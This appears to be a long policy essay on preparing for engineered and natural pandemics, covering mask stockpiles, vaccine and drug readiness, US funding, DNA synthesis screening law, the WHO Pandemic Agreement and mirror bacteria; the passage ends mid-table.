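Cost is the usual objection to stockpiles. Buying $2 billion of masks, spread over ten years, costs $200 million a year, before new filters and storage. At the experts' estimate of a 0.3% yearly chance of a large human-caused epidemic, the masks pay for themselves if they would prevent about $67 billion of damage in such an epidemic. One that only just met the experts' definition might not do that much damage in one country, but another COVID-19 would do many times more. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that a stockpile would cost employers about $3 per critical worker per year, and that an infected employee costs them up to $340 a day. At the top figure, preventing one sick day a year for every 113 workers would cover the cost of the stockpile. Improving the air in buildings is harder to justify on pandemics alone, but filters, unlike stockpiled masks, are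 also useful between pandemics because they remove smoke and ordinary winter viruses.

The budget argument is partly about institutions. Walker and colleagues note that the national stockpile has traditionally held products without a commercial market, such as smallpox vaccine, and has no specific mandate to stock masks. The stockpile bought its masks with emergency money that has now run out. Participants at the 2024 meeting complained that people had been discussing reusable respirators for more than two decades.

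People may be reluctant to wear elastomerics, which muffle speech, look alarming and collect condensation. Speakers at a workshop reported in the National Academies' *Personal Protective Equipment for Influenza A(H5N1) in High-Risk Farm Settings* (2026) described heat as a serious barrier to wearing tight-fitting masks in milking parlours. But Walker and colleagues cite a 2016 survey of 1,152 health workers who preferred elastomerics to N95s in high-risk situations, and a larger 2021 survey in which about half preferred reusable respirators. Snyder-Beattie expects most people to put up with discomfort if infection means death. That seems right once people know the disease is deadly, but they may not know this in the first weeks of an outbreak. If a disease causes no symptoms for years, only a trusted warning could persuade them.

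Rules can also delay distribution, because US employers normally have to arrange medical evaluations before handing out elastomerics. Occupational Health & Safety's *Respiratory Protection* (2026) describes a federal proposal to drop those evaluations for N95s and loose-fitting powered respirators, but not for elastomerics, the masks best suited to a stockpile. The government could at least announce in advance when it would suspend the requirement. Storing the masks at workplaces would also make the 24-hour target much easier to meet, and each takes up about as much room as a large coffee mug.

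Obsolescence is less of a concern for masks than for most technology. A filter catches particles based on their size and motion, so no change to a virus's genes will get it through. AI may well design a more comfortable mask later, but the old one will still protect people, and a country that paid $10 for it will have lost little. Far-UVC lamps are a riskier purchase because a cheaper light source could replace them within a few years. That argues for testing lamps in some hospitals now and delaying large orders.

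Finally, masks and clean air do little against diseases spread by mosquitoes, food or sex. Snyder-Beattie replies that the lungs are the hardest route to defend. Their surface area is about 10,000 times that of the eyes, people can't stop breathing for long, and rich countries have largely controlled waterborne diseases. Goggles are also much easier to improvise than a good mask. Masks would protect less against a pathogen that fills the outdoor air, because the wearer gets no help from anyone else's mask. The protection factor would be 100 instead of 10,000, and Snyder-Beattie is unsure that this would be enough. Some elastomeric respirators have factors above 300 or even 1,000, so a government worried about this case could buy them for the workers who spend longest outdoors, such as those who repair power lines.

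## Preparing to make vaccines and drugs before the pathogen is known

Masks and filters gain time, but a country still needs a vaccine or a drug to end the emergency. Although most vaccines have to be designed for a particular pathogen, the COVID-19 vaccines suggest that work should start before the pathogen appears, because designing the vaccine for the virus was the quickest part.

### The COVID-19 vaccine timeline

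The table follows the vaccine from the American company Moderna, with a few dates for the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine and for supply in general.

| Date | Event | Days since the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2020 | Scientists in China publish the virus's genetic sequence | 0 |
| 13 January 2020 | Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) settle the vaccine's design | 2 |
| 16 March 2020 | First volunteer receives an injection | 65 |
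| 27 July 2020 | Trial in about 30,000 people begins | 198 |
| 2 December 2020 | Britain authorises the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine | 326 |
| 8 December 2020 | First injection outside a trial | 332 |
| 18 December 2020 | The United States authorises Moderna's vaccine | 342 |
| 19 April 2021 | Every American adult is eligible | 464 |
| 31 December 2021 | Fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries have had a dose | 720 |

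Designing Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine took two days, so an AI that designed it instantly would have made it available only two days sooner. Making a small batch, checking its purity and getting permission to inject it took the next nine weeks. The large trial then had to wait for enough participants to catch COVID-19. US regulators also wanted at least half the participants to have had two months of follow-up after their second dose. That dose came four weeks after the first, so about three months of the trial could hardly have been shortened.

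Supplying enough vaccine for the world took longer still, more than two years according to BFI's *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (2022), a summary from an economics institute at the University of Chicago. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) estimated from official death counts that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in their first year. It also estimated that vaccines would have prevented 45% more deaths in low-income countries than they did if every country had vaccinated 20% of its people by the end of 2021, the target of the international vaccine-sharing scheme COVAX. If every country had reached the World Health Organization (WHO) target of 40%, the increase would have been 111%.

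### Why the design took only two days

Messenger RNA (mRNA) carries the instructions cells use to make proteins. An mRNA vaccine contains the instructions for one viral protein, so the body makes that protein and learns to recognise it. Researchers first got mouse muscle to make proteins from injected mRNA in 1990. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed that altering one of mRNA's building blocks prevented a harmful immune reaction. Other groups developed the fatty particles that carry RNA into cells, and the first medicine to use them reached patients in 2018.

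Coronavirus research mattered just as much. After the SARS outbreak of 2003 and the discovery of the related MERS virus in 2012, researchers studied the spike protein these viruses use to enter cells. The spike changes shape during entry, and antibodies against the later shape give poor protection. In 2017 a team including Barney Graham and Jason McLellan reported that two small changes locked the MERS spike in its earlier shape. Moderna and NIH made the matching changes to the new virus's spike.

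The two-day design therefore rested on about 30 years of work. For HIV, which lacks a good target, there is still no vaccine after more than 40 years of research. If the next pandemic pathogen comes from a little-studied family, design could take months or years, and AI might then save far more than two days.

### What people can prepare

A *vaccine platform* is a standard way of making vaccines in which only the part specific to the pathogen changes. In an mRNA platform, that part is the genetic message. In Oxford University's ChAdOx1 platform, it is a gene from the pathogen, carried by a harmless virus. Much of what regulators and factory staff learn from one vaccine on a platform applies to the next. However, no platform suits every pathogen, according to an assessment by the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international funder of vaccine development.

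Developers can also make a *prototype vaccine* for each virus family. They choose one member of the family, work out which protein to target, and take the vaccine through early trials in people. If a relative of that virus later causes an outbreak, they already know roughly which protein and dose to use. CEPI has projects on viruses from 13 families. AI will probably improve the designs, but developers can test prototypes now and replace the proteins later.

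Researchers can run smaller vaccine trials if they know a *correlate of protection*, an immune measurement that predicts whether a vaccinated person will be protected. Regulators accept each year's new influenza vaccines largely on this basis, without waiting to see who falls ill. To find a correlate for another virus, researchers need data from people or animals exposed to it, and they can collect these data before a pandemic.

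Hospitals can also agree on trial protocols beforehand. Britain's RECOVERY trial enrolled its first patient in March 2020, nine days after its organisers drafted the protocol. By mid-June it had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among COVID-19 patients on ventilators by about a third. The drug and the factories to make it already existed, and the hospitals already belonged to a national research network.

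The most ambitious preparation is to stockpile a vaccine that protects against a whole group of viruses. *Quantifying the impact of a broadly protective sarbecovirus vaccine* models this for the group that includes the SARS and COVID-19 viruses. In its main scenarios, every country has enough doses for 40% to 80% of eligible people before the pandemic starts. Such a stockpile would remove the wait for manufacturing, but it means buying billions of doses that protect against only one of many groups of viruses and may expire unused.

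### Making doses before the trial ends

Companies normally build up production after a trial succeeds. *At-risk manufacturing* means building factories or making doses before anyone knows whether the product works. The US government paid several companies to do this in 2020, which is why millions of doses were ready within weeks of authorisation.

Suppose a government can spend *K* on early doses of a vaccine that has a probability *p* of working. If the vaccine works, the government would have bought the doses anyway, so on average it wastes (1 − *p*) × *K*. If early production brings the doses forward by *t* months, and each month prevents damage worth *M*, the order pays for itself when

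*p* × *t* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *K*.

For a $2 billion order with an even chance of success and a gain of four months, *M* has to exceed $500 million a month. By BFI's figures, COVID-19 cost the world nearly $14 trillion in lost output by 2024, an average of more than $200 billion a month, so *M* could easily exceed that threshold for an order covering even a small share of the world's population.

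Several of the vaccines backed in 2020 failed. Australia had ordered 51 million doses of a University of Queensland vaccine that made recipients test falsely positive for HIV, and the German company CureVac's first mRNA vaccine gave too little protection. The usual answer is to back several candidates. If five each have an independent 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%. The true chance is lower if they all target the same protein, because they may then fail for the same reason. CEPI tries to limit this risk by backing different technologies. CEPI's *African Bundibugyo ebolavirus vaccine candidate to be advanced to clinical trials* (2026) describes a vaccine built on a modified smallpox-vaccine virus, the fifth that CEPI has supported against this Ebola virus.

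Reserved factories can fail as well. From 2012 the US government paid Emergent BioSolutions to keep a plant in Baltimore available for a pandemic. When the pandemic came, workers there mixed up ingredients from two vaccines and ruined about 15 million doses of one of them. A factory that makes vaccines or other biological products every week is less likely to make such mistakes than one that has mostly stood idle.

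### The 100 Days Mission

In 2021 the G7 countries endorsed a goal of having tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. For vaccines, "ready" means that a regulator has authorised emergency use and factories can begin large-scale production. Vaccinating most of the world would take many more months.

Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of the 100 Days Mission for Vaccines on COVID-19*, used a mathematical model to simulate the pandemic as if vaccines had been available that early. They estimated that the Mission would have prevented 8.33 million more deaths and saved $14.35 trillion, a figure that assigns a monetary value to years of life. Vaccination would have begun about 230 days sooner, and each day gained would have prevented about 36,000 deaths on average. Low- and middle-income countries would have accounted for 4.8 million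 of the deaths prevented, according to the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine. Barnsley and colleagues estimated that faster vaccines combined with more investment in manufacturing and health systems would have prevented 11.01 million deaths, about a third more than faster vaccines alone.

Making vaccines and drugs quickly would not be enough to contain a fast epidemic. If infections double every three days, they double 33 times in 100 days, enough to go from one person to more than the world's population. If masks, clean air and distancing lengthen the doubling time to 20 days, infections grow only 32-fold over the same period.

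The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's latest *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) concludes that the target is "not yet achievable in many areas". Its yearly scorecard found that only three vaccine candidates had advanced to a new trial stage. Candidates against Ebola and Rift Valley fever entered mid-stage trials, and one against mpox entered a late-stage trial. Research funding for priority diseases fell by 29% in 2024, excluding COVID-19 and two diseases the scorecard had just added. H5N1 bird flu research received about $50 million, similar to what SARS and MERS received before COVID-19, although H5N1 had already spread through American poultry and dairy herds.

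Treatments are further behind than vaccines, and the Secretariat found that the steepest cuts had been to treatments. Test makers have trouble getting samples of dangerous viruses to check their products, and over 90% of the people consulted for a 2025 review called this a critical constraint. Better software would do little to make samples easier to get, but laboratories could collect and store them now.

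### An Ebola outbreak as a test

In May 2026 the Democratic Republic of Congo declared an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the better-known Zaire Ebola virus. The outbreak became the first large test of the Mission's methods. *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* (Lurie and Kelland, 2026) describes CEPI's part in the response. Lurie and Kelland work for CEPI, which was asking for another $128 million at the time, but they are frank about the result.

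Within three days of the international emergency declaration, CEPI had activated networks of laboratories, manufacturers and trial experts that it had set up in advance. It awarded the first vaccine contracts within two weeks. The Serum Institute of India made enough active ingredient for the first trials of Oxford's vaccine in 14 days. Volunteers received the first experimental doses 80 days after the first reported case, less than half the time it took in the West African epidemic of 2014–16, but no vaccine had been approved by day 100.

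The next stage was slower. In mid-October, the main efficacy trial was still waiting for ethical and regulatory approval, according to CEPI's *Final preparations underway for pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial* (2026). It began later that month with Ervebo, a vaccine licensed against Zaire Ebola virus that may or may not work against Bundibugyo. Oxford's vaccine joined the trial on 30 November, 199 days after the country declared the outbreak. By then the Serum Institute had made about 620,000 doses, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026), so a shortage of vaccine did not hold up the trial.

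CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026) reports more than 7,200 confirmed cases by 13 September, and Xinhua's *First vaccine targeting Bundibugyo Ebola virus enters efficacy trial in DR Congo* (2026) reports 12,366 cases and 6,082 deaths by 29 November. Scientists identified Bundibugyo virus in 2007, but nobody had tested a vaccine against it in people before this year. If the early trials had taken place in, say, 2023, the efficacy trial might have begun in the summer. The trial vaccinates the contacts of each patient, so health workers would still have needed to find them, and Lurie and Kelland describe contact tracing as far from adequate.

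A pandemic would strain different parts of the system. Participants would be easy to find, but 620,000 doses would not go far.

### What advance capacity is worth

The best-known estimate of the value of spare factories comes from *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2023), the full study behind BFI's summary. The study considers a programme that spends $60 billion on vaccine factories and supplies of ingredients, then $5 billion a year. The programme would give the world enough capacity to vaccinate 70% of its people against a new virus within six months. At two doses each, that is about 11 billion doses, roughly what manufacturers made in all of 2021.

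They expect that investing before a pandemic, rather than waiting for one, would bring a net gain of more than $500 billion in present value, which counts future money for less than today's. The United States would gain over $60 billion from a programme of its own. The Development Innovation Lab, also at the University of Chicago, puts Brazil's gain at $57 per person. Countries that act alone benefit because their own people get the first doses, though a joint programme would be more efficient.

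Glennerster and colleagues put the expected damage from future pandemics at more than $700 billion a year, or nearly $18 trillion in present value. These figures imply a discount rate of about 4%. At that rate, spending $5 billion a year for ever has a present value of about $125 billion, which brings the programme's total cost to around $185 billion. To produce a net gain of $500 billion, the programme has to prevent about $685 billion of damage, less than 4% of the expected total.

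The result depends most on the assumptions about how often severe pandemics happen and how much damage they do, because the benefit changes in proportion to the expected damage while the cost stays the same. If the expected damage were half as large, the net gain would fall by more than two-thirds, to about $160 billion. The programme would break even at about 27% of the assumed damage, which is a comfortable margin for an estimate of this kind.

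The frequencies come from a study by Marco Marani and colleagues of epidemics since 1600. Glennerster's slides for *The Value of Pandemic Preparedness* (2022) acknowledge that a long record is necessary because pandemics are rare, but that the risks change over time, for instance with the arrival of antibiotics. Antibiotics make the risk lower than the old record suggests, but AI-assisted attacks, which the record does not include, may make it higher.

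The programme also depends on having a vaccine to make. If trials take a year, the factories stand idle for most of that time, and factories equipped only for mRNA are of little use if the vaccine that works is protein-based. Funding trial sites and several vaccine platforms therefore protects the much larger investment in factories.

Companies will not build this capacity on their own. Glennerster, Che and colleagues argue in *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics* that manufacturers have too little incentive to work quickly or expand production. A company that delivers a dose six months earlier earns roughly the same price, although the buyer may avoid six months of closed schools. Governments can strengthen these incentives by paying for reserved capacity or paying more for early doses.

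### What AI has changed so far

The clearest improvement is in designing proteins that bind to a chosen target, as antibodies and many other treatments do. In *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (War on the Rocks, 2026), Kaelber estimates that about one design in a thousand worked in 2022 and about half did in 2025. At those rates, a laboratory that wanted a 95% chance of at least one success would have had to test about 3,000 designs in 2022 and five in 2025.

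Feldman and Feldman (2025) point out in *The U.S. Cannot Prevent Every AI Biothreat—But It Can Outpace Them* that a treatment must not only bind to its target but also be safe and possible to manufacture in bulk. If half of all designs bind, a fifth of those are safe, and a fifth of the safe ones are practical to make, only 2% pass every test. The laboratory then needs about 150 designs to have a good chance of finding one that does, which is still manageable. Finding out which designs are safe is harder, because the data on toxicity and failed trials needed to train a model to predict safety are mostly private, scattered or missing. Companies and health agencies could begin pooling these data now.

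For vaccines, AI helps to choose which part of a virus to target and to predict which strains will spread. VaxSeer, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, makes such predictions for influenza. The Secretariat counts more than 1,100 biological AI systems in 76 countries, so developers may have more trouble choosing a reliable tool than finding one. The most useful project it mentions may be that of the Ellison Institute and Oxford, which are using AI to predict correlates of protection from studies that deliberately infect volunteers. If that works, it could shorten an efficacy trial by months, whereas a better design tool would have shortened Moderna's schedule by two days.

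Antibodies show why the choice of product matters as much as the speed of design. They protect within hours, while a vaccine takes weeks to produce a full response. In November 2020, a month before the first vaccines, US regulators authorised bamlanivimab, an antibody that AbCellera and Eli Lilly had developed from the blood of a recovered patient. But each dose contained 700 milligrams of antibody, so treating a billion people would have required 700 tonnes, compared with about 200 kilograms of mRNA to give them two doses each of Moderna's vaccine. An AI that found an equally good antibody effective at a hundredth of the dose would increase supply more than one that found the original within hours.

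Antiviral pills are easier to store and distribute, but they take longer to develop. Pfizer began work on the COVID-19 drug in Paxlovid in 2020, drawing on a compound it had made after the 2003 SARS outbreak, and US regulators authorised it in December 2021. AI could shorten the chemistry considerably, but trials would then take up most of the remaining development time, as with the lung drug rentosertib.

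### Whether countermeasures can keep up with an attacker

Kaelber, who works on AI-assisted bioengineering and on viruses that jump between species, argues against both alarm and complacency. AI tools already let moderately skilled people change existing viruses, for example by altering which species they infect or which drugs work against them. The tools cannot yet design a virus from scratch, and an attacker still needs materials from the biology supply chain. Kaelber concludes that the main defence is being able to counter pandemics of known viruses, with a few AI-specific additions. This strongly supports making prototype vaccines, because an altered virus would still belong to a known family.

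Feldman and Feldman are less hopeful about the defenders' chances, because an attacker has to succeed only once and can start from a natural pathogen, while defenders have to meet all the requirements for a safe treatment each time. Kaelber's own premise supports part of this worry. If AI can help someone make a virus resistant to existing drugs, it can help them get round whatever a government is known to have stockpiled.

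The evolution of the Covid-19 virus has already tested how quickly drugs and vaccines can be adapted. In April 2021, five months after authorising the antibody drug bamlanivimab, US regulators withdrew permission to use it alone because new variants resisted it. Vaccines lost less of their effectiveness but were slow to update. South African scientists reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, and the United States authorised updated vaccines 280 days later. Regulators had told manufacturers which version they wanted only 62 days before that authorisation. Much of the earlier delay was spent studying candidates and deciding which to use. With the platform, the factories and an accepted way of approving changes already in place, two months was enough to adapt the vaccine.

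An attacker also faces obstacles that natural evolution does not. Changes that hide a virus from antibodies can make it less infectious, and an attacker cannot test how well it spreads between people without risking an epidemic. Once the virus is released, defenders can study it directly instead of guessing. These obstacles would deter a small group more than a state, which could prepare several viruses and release them together. If each virus needed its own vaccine, factories that could make enough of one vaccine for the world in six months would need 30 months to make enough of five. An mRNA vaccine can combine several targets in one injection, but the combination would still need testing.

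For these reasons, a government that worries about deliberate attacks should spend less on large stocks of a single drug or vaccine and more on platforms, trial networks and factories that it can adapt to another agent. Feldman and Feldman similarly recommend plants that can switch to emergency production within days, stored ingredients, and regular exercises that start with an imagined AI-designed pathogen and end with the delivery of a treatment. Their goal of designing a treatment in days looks plausible, but making it in weeks looks optimistic.

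### US funding since 2025

The United States has been the largest funder of this work, but most of its recent decisions have reduced support for it. In August 2025 the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), the federal agency that funds the later stages of developing countermeasures, ended 22 mRNA projects, including an inhalable powder vaccine at Emory University. The government valued the cuts at $500 million, though the Secretariat thinks this was probably the contracts' maximum value. The Secretariat also reports the closure of Project NextGen, which was developing better COVID-19 vaccines, and of NIH's centres for discovering antiviral drugs.

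The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said that mRNA vaccines did not protect well against infections of the upper airways, and that the money would go to platforms that keep working as viruses mutate. NIH has been developing one such candidate, an influenza vaccine made from whole inactivated viruses, which protected animals against a wide range of strains. If it also does so in people, a country could vaccinate before a pandemic and would depend less on making vaccines quickly, but if it doesn't, the United States will have weakened the platform it could adapt fastest. American developers account for 72% of the mRNA candidates in human trials worldwide, so other countries could not quickly replace them.

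The *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026), published in July by ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office, estimates that the civilian agencies need $66.9 billion for fiscal years 2025 to 2029. If funding stays at the level proposed for 2026, they will fall short by about half, or $33.5 billion, of which $27.9 billion is BARDA's. By design, the estimate does not account for competing demands on the federal budget, so it is closer to a list of requests than a forecast. The report still lists the antiviral centres among NIH's activities, which makes it hard to tell how much of their work continues.

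Pandemic influenza gets the largest share, $15.65 billion, partly to meet a goal of producing and distributing a vaccine within 12 weeks of a pandemic declaration. Other priority virus families, including coronaviruses and the families of Lassa, Nipah and Zika viruses, get $1.42 billion under a separate heading. Influenza deserves a lot of money, but an eleven-to-one ratio is hard to reconcile with the fact that a coronavirus caused the last pandemic. BARDA's current funding also does not cover buying countermeasures for emerging diseases, or their late-stage development, unless they are for influenza or an officially designated threat, or are part of work that applies to many threats. A prototype vaccine could therefore pass its early trials and then have no federal buyer.

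Defence ministries could also provide money, since soldiers need the same vaccines. Brown University Pandemic Center's *Report Release* (2026) summarises a study with CEPI and RAND Europe that recommends joint investment plans and standing emergency finance for health and defence agencies.

The American budget assumes that BARDA's funding will rise from $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2026 to $13.7 billion in fiscal year 2027, which began in October. Even if Congress provided the money, BARDA would struggle to spend nearly eight times as much in one year, because the companies it pays would first have to hire staff, order equipment and find trial sites.

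## Passing the laws and agreements that prevention depends on

Vaccines, masks and filters limit the damage once a pathogen is spreading. Laws and agreements can reduce the chance that anyone makes or releases one, and they usually cost much less than a factory. An AI system can draft an adequate bill in minutes, but passing it still takes years, because most of the work is getting people with different interests to accept the same text.

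### Where the time goes

A bill needs a sponsor, hearings and votes. After it passes, an agency normally has to write detailed rules, ask for comments and give companies time to comply. Treaty negotiators have to check each change with their governments. Each country then has to *ratify* the treaty, which means formally agreeing to be bound by it, often after a vote in its parliament.

AI could greatly speed up drafting, translation and the reading of public comments, and it might find compromises that people miss. The WHO has 194 member countries and prefers to decide by consensus. If each country independently had a 99% chance of accepting a draft, the chance that all would accept it would be 0.99^194, or about 14%. Wording that raised each country's chance to 99.9% would raise the overall chance to about 82%. However, governments watch one another, so their decisions aren't independent,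 and one may hold out for a concession on something else, which better wording won't solve.

All of this time can be shortened, unlike the time cells take to grow. Britain's Coronavirus Act went from introduction to law in six days in March 2020. Politicians can act very fast when they are frightened, but by then it is too late for prevention, and even a law passed that quickly can't create a trained inspectorate in the same week.

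### What sellers of DNA check

Laboratories order synthetic DNA by sending a company the sequence they want. In 2002 scientists in New York State made infectious poliovirus from DNA ordered this way, without a sample of the virus. So someone who can buy the right DNA may not need to steal a pathogen or find one in nature, though turning DNA into a working virus still takes skill.

Companies that screen their orders use software to compare each sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and a specialist usually examines any match. They also confirm who the customer is and, if the sequence is dangerous, check whether the customer has a legitimate use for it.

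As DNA has become cheaper, the specialists' time has become a larger share of the cost, so a company that skips the checks can undercut one that makes them. This is the main economic argument for a law. Another argument is that an attacker can try several sellers. If a fifth of sellers don't screen, an attacker who approaches five at random has a 1 − 0.8^5 = 67% chance of reaching at least one that doesn't. If every seller that screens catches the order and alerts the police, who act at once, the attacker must choose a seller that doesn't screen at the first attempt, and the chance falls to 20%. Sentinel Bio's *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026) sets a target of more than 80% of companies screening both orders and customers by 2030. The example suggests that reporting matters about as much as reaching that target.

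### Twenty-one years to a binding American rule

*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the history of the American rules. By the early 2000s, a few companies were voluntarily screening orders. In December 2006 a federal advisory board recommended mandatory standards and proposed that federally funded scientists buy only from companies that met them. Officials chose voluntary guidance instead, partly because they expected it to be easier to update than a law. They published it in 2010 and did not revise it until 2023. A review that began in 2018 lapsed, and officials had to start again in 2020.

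President Biden ordered a binding rule for federally funded buyers in October 2023, and the White House published it six months later, to take effect in April 2025. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a replacement within 90 days. The replacement appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and will be in full force in October 2027, almost 21 years after the board's recommendation.

The change of president caused less delay than these dates suggest. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, the stricter half of the old rule was not due until October 2026. That half would have lowered the minimum length of DNA companies had to screen from 200 units to 50, and it will be a year late.

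The new policy is also stronger than the old one, under which companies vouched for themselves. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two biosecurity specialists at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, explains that NIST, the federal standards agency, will now verify screening software and test sellers. Benchtop machines, which print DNA inside a laboratory, may run only jobs that verified software has approved. Scientists who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

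The policy still does not apply to privately funded buyers, who do about a quarter of American research on human pathogens. The Chinese news report *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays other criticisms from American scientists. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy does not cover benchtop machines already in use, and Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts that NIST will get enough money to do so much so quickly.

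Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, would extend screening beyond federally funded buyers. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) announces an open letter supporting such a law, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and by leaders of American DNA companies. But any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in January will have to start again. NTI wants the next Congress to act early and the Commerce Department to issue rules within a year. Even on that schedule, the rules would not arrive until about 2028.

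Officials spent roughly eight and a half of the 21 years drafting, consulting on and revising guidance and policies. If AI had made all that work ten times faster, it would have saved more than seven years. But for most of the other 12 years, officials were not writing anything, because nobody with enough authority had told them to. Once a president told them to, the first binding rule took six months.

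An earlier rule might also have been poor. In 2010 a National Academies study found that nobody could reliably predict from a genetic sequence whether an organism would cause disease, so companies could screen only against lists of known dangers. That was a good reason to keep the technical standards flexible, but not to leave screening itself voluntary.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain published guidance on nucleic acid synthesis screening in October 2024 for buyers, sellers and makers of benchtop synthesis machines. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes the guidance as voluntary, with no enforcement mechanism like the American funding rule.

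The European Union's plan is more ambitious but started later. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require every company selling or making synthetic DNA in the EU to screen, with fines of up to 5% of worldwide yearly revenue. Mehta and Hopkins report that adoption is expected in 2027. Save Our Seeds' *GM microbes* (2026), from a group that campaigns against looser rules, reports that the European Parliament voted in November on the release of genetically modified microbes and that talks with member governments begin on 7 December. Those talks concern a companion directive, so they are not a sign of progress on the screening requirement, which is in the main regulation.

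The EU's Biotech Act may not be ready by 2027, judging by the EU's recent law on gene-edited plants. The Commission proposed that law in July 2023, and Parliament gave final approval 35 months later, in June 2026. OFI Magazine's *European Parliament passes landmark new genomic techniques regulation* reports that a two-year implementation period follows. At the same pace, the EU would adopt the Biotech Act in November 2028 and apply it in late 2030. Screening may go faster because it is much less controversial than gene-edited food, but it is part of a long bill that also covers subjects on which governments disagree.

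American rules may reach other countries sooner than their own laws do. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American buyers make 30% to 40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA. A foreign company that wants federally funded customers will have to meet the American standard, though it could still sell unscreened DNA to everyone else.

### The WHO Pandemic Agreement

On 1 December 2021 the World Health Assembly, in which all WHO members vote, decided to negotiate an agreement on preventing and responding to pandemics. The negotiators began work in February 2022 and missed their deadline of May 2024, so the Assembly gave them another year. They settled the text in April 2025. The following month a committee approved it by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, and the Assembly adopted it on 20 May 2025, almost three and a half years after deciding to negotiate it. The United States had left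 the talks in January 2025 and has since left the WHO.

The agreement did not take effect when it was adopted, because negotiators had left the hardest question to a later annex on sharing pathogens. Under the planned system, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their pandemic vaccines, drugs and tests available to the WHO as they produced them, and would donate at least half of that share. Poorer countries want firm guarantees before they share, while countries with large drug industries want fast access without heavy obligations on companies.

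The dispute is older than COVID-19. In early 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of H5N1 bird flu because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. WHO members took until 2011 to agree on a sharing system, and it covers only influenza. A similar agreement may now be harder to reach, because a company can design an mRNA vaccine from a genetic sequence alone, and a country that has put the sequence online has little left to trade.

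The Assembly set May 2026 as the target for the annex. Countries can sign and ratify the agreement only once the Assembly has adopted the annex, and 60 must ratify before it takes effect. The recent treaty on the high seas also needed 60 ratifications, which took two years. At that pace, even if the annex were finished on time, the agreement would take effect in mid-2028, six and a half years after the decision to negotiate. AI could plausibly have saved several months of drafting and translation, but not the time countries take to ratify.

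The agreement is also limited because the WHO cannot order a country to change its laws or hand over vaccines. The annex is probably its most useful part, because companies would sign contracts before a pandemic, when none of them knows whose product will work.

### Mirror bacteria as a test of acting early

Screening rules and the Pandemic Agreement deal with dangers that already exist. Nobody has made mirror bacteria, whose proteins and DNA would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. They are therefore a test of whether people can agree on limits based only on a forecast.

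In December 2024 Kate Adamala and 37 colleagues warned in *Science* that such an organism could be extraordinarily dangerous. They judged that creating one was probably at least a decade away and would require large investments and major technical advances.

They are alarmed because mirror bacteria might escape the defences that control ordinary bacteria. Immune systems detect many bacteria by the shape of their molecules, and cut up bacterial proteins to prepare a fuller response. Mirror molecules would often have the wrong shape to trigger detection, and mirror proteins would resist cutting. Most of the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check would be unable to attack mirror ones. A mirror bacterium might therefore infect people, animals and plants, and persist in soil and water where nobody could remove it.

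All of this is inferred from experiments with mirror molecules, because no mirror bacterium exists to test. Such a bacterium might not find enough food, since many nutrients come in the wrong form for it. Adamala and colleagues answer that some nutrients have no mirror form, and that ordinary bacteria can grow on them. The case for restraint does not need certainty, however. Most of the expected medical benefits come from mirror molecules, which chemists can make without a living organism, so we would lose little by giving up the organism.

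Scientists have moved quickly since the warning. A meeting in February 2025 marked 50 years since biologists debated limits on genetic engineering at Asilomar in California. Many participants signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research shows convincingly that it would be safe. Conferences followed that year in Paris and Manchester, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium, but none of these statements is binding on laboratories.

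### Where to draw the line

The remaining dispute is about how far short of a whole mirror bacterium research should stop. One proposed limit is the mirror ribosome, the mirror version of the machine cells use to make proteins. A mirror ribosome could make long mirror proteins, which chemists find very hard to synthesise without one. The body breaks down mirror proteins slowly, so drugs made from them could last longer. But a mirror ribosome would also supply one of the most difficult parts of a mirror cell.

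Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose laboratory makes mirror enzymes, argues that mirror molecules are a long way from mirror life and that broad limits would block valuable research. Supporters of an earlier limit reply that the last step to a mirror cell may be quick once all the parts exist, and that a ban on that step alone would then depend on every capable laboratory obeying it. Their argument is more persuasive than Zhu's for a mirror ribosome, because publishing a method for making one cannot be undone. It is much weaker for short mirror proteins, which chemists already make and which hardly bring a mirror cell any closer.

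How soon governments need to decide depends on how long an agreement would take, and past rules vary enormously.

| Rule | Counted from | Until | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Coronavirus Act | Introduction, March 2020 | Law, March 2020 | 6 days |
| US guidelines on early genetic engineering | Scientists' public warning, July 1974 | Publication, June 1976 | 2 years |
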